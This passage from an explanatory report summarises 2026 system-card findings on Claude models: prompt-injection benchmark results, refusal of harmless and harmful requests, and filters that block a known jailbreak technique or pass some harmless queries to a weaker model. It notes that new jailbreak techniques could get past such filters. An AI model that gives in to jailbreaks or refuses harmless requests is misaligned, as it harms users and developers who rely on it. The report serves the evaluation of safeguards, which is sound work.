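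Results in newer system cards are mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's answers on Anthropic's website, so developers who used it without them would get less protection.

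Much of the protection against misuse can also come from filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable so that everyone can use it. However, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put this at under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless.

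Developers can update a filter without retraining the model, which helps when they discover a new attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Like the test of old attacks on Gemini 2.5, that figure measures protection against a technique the developers already knew, and new techniques could succeed much more often.
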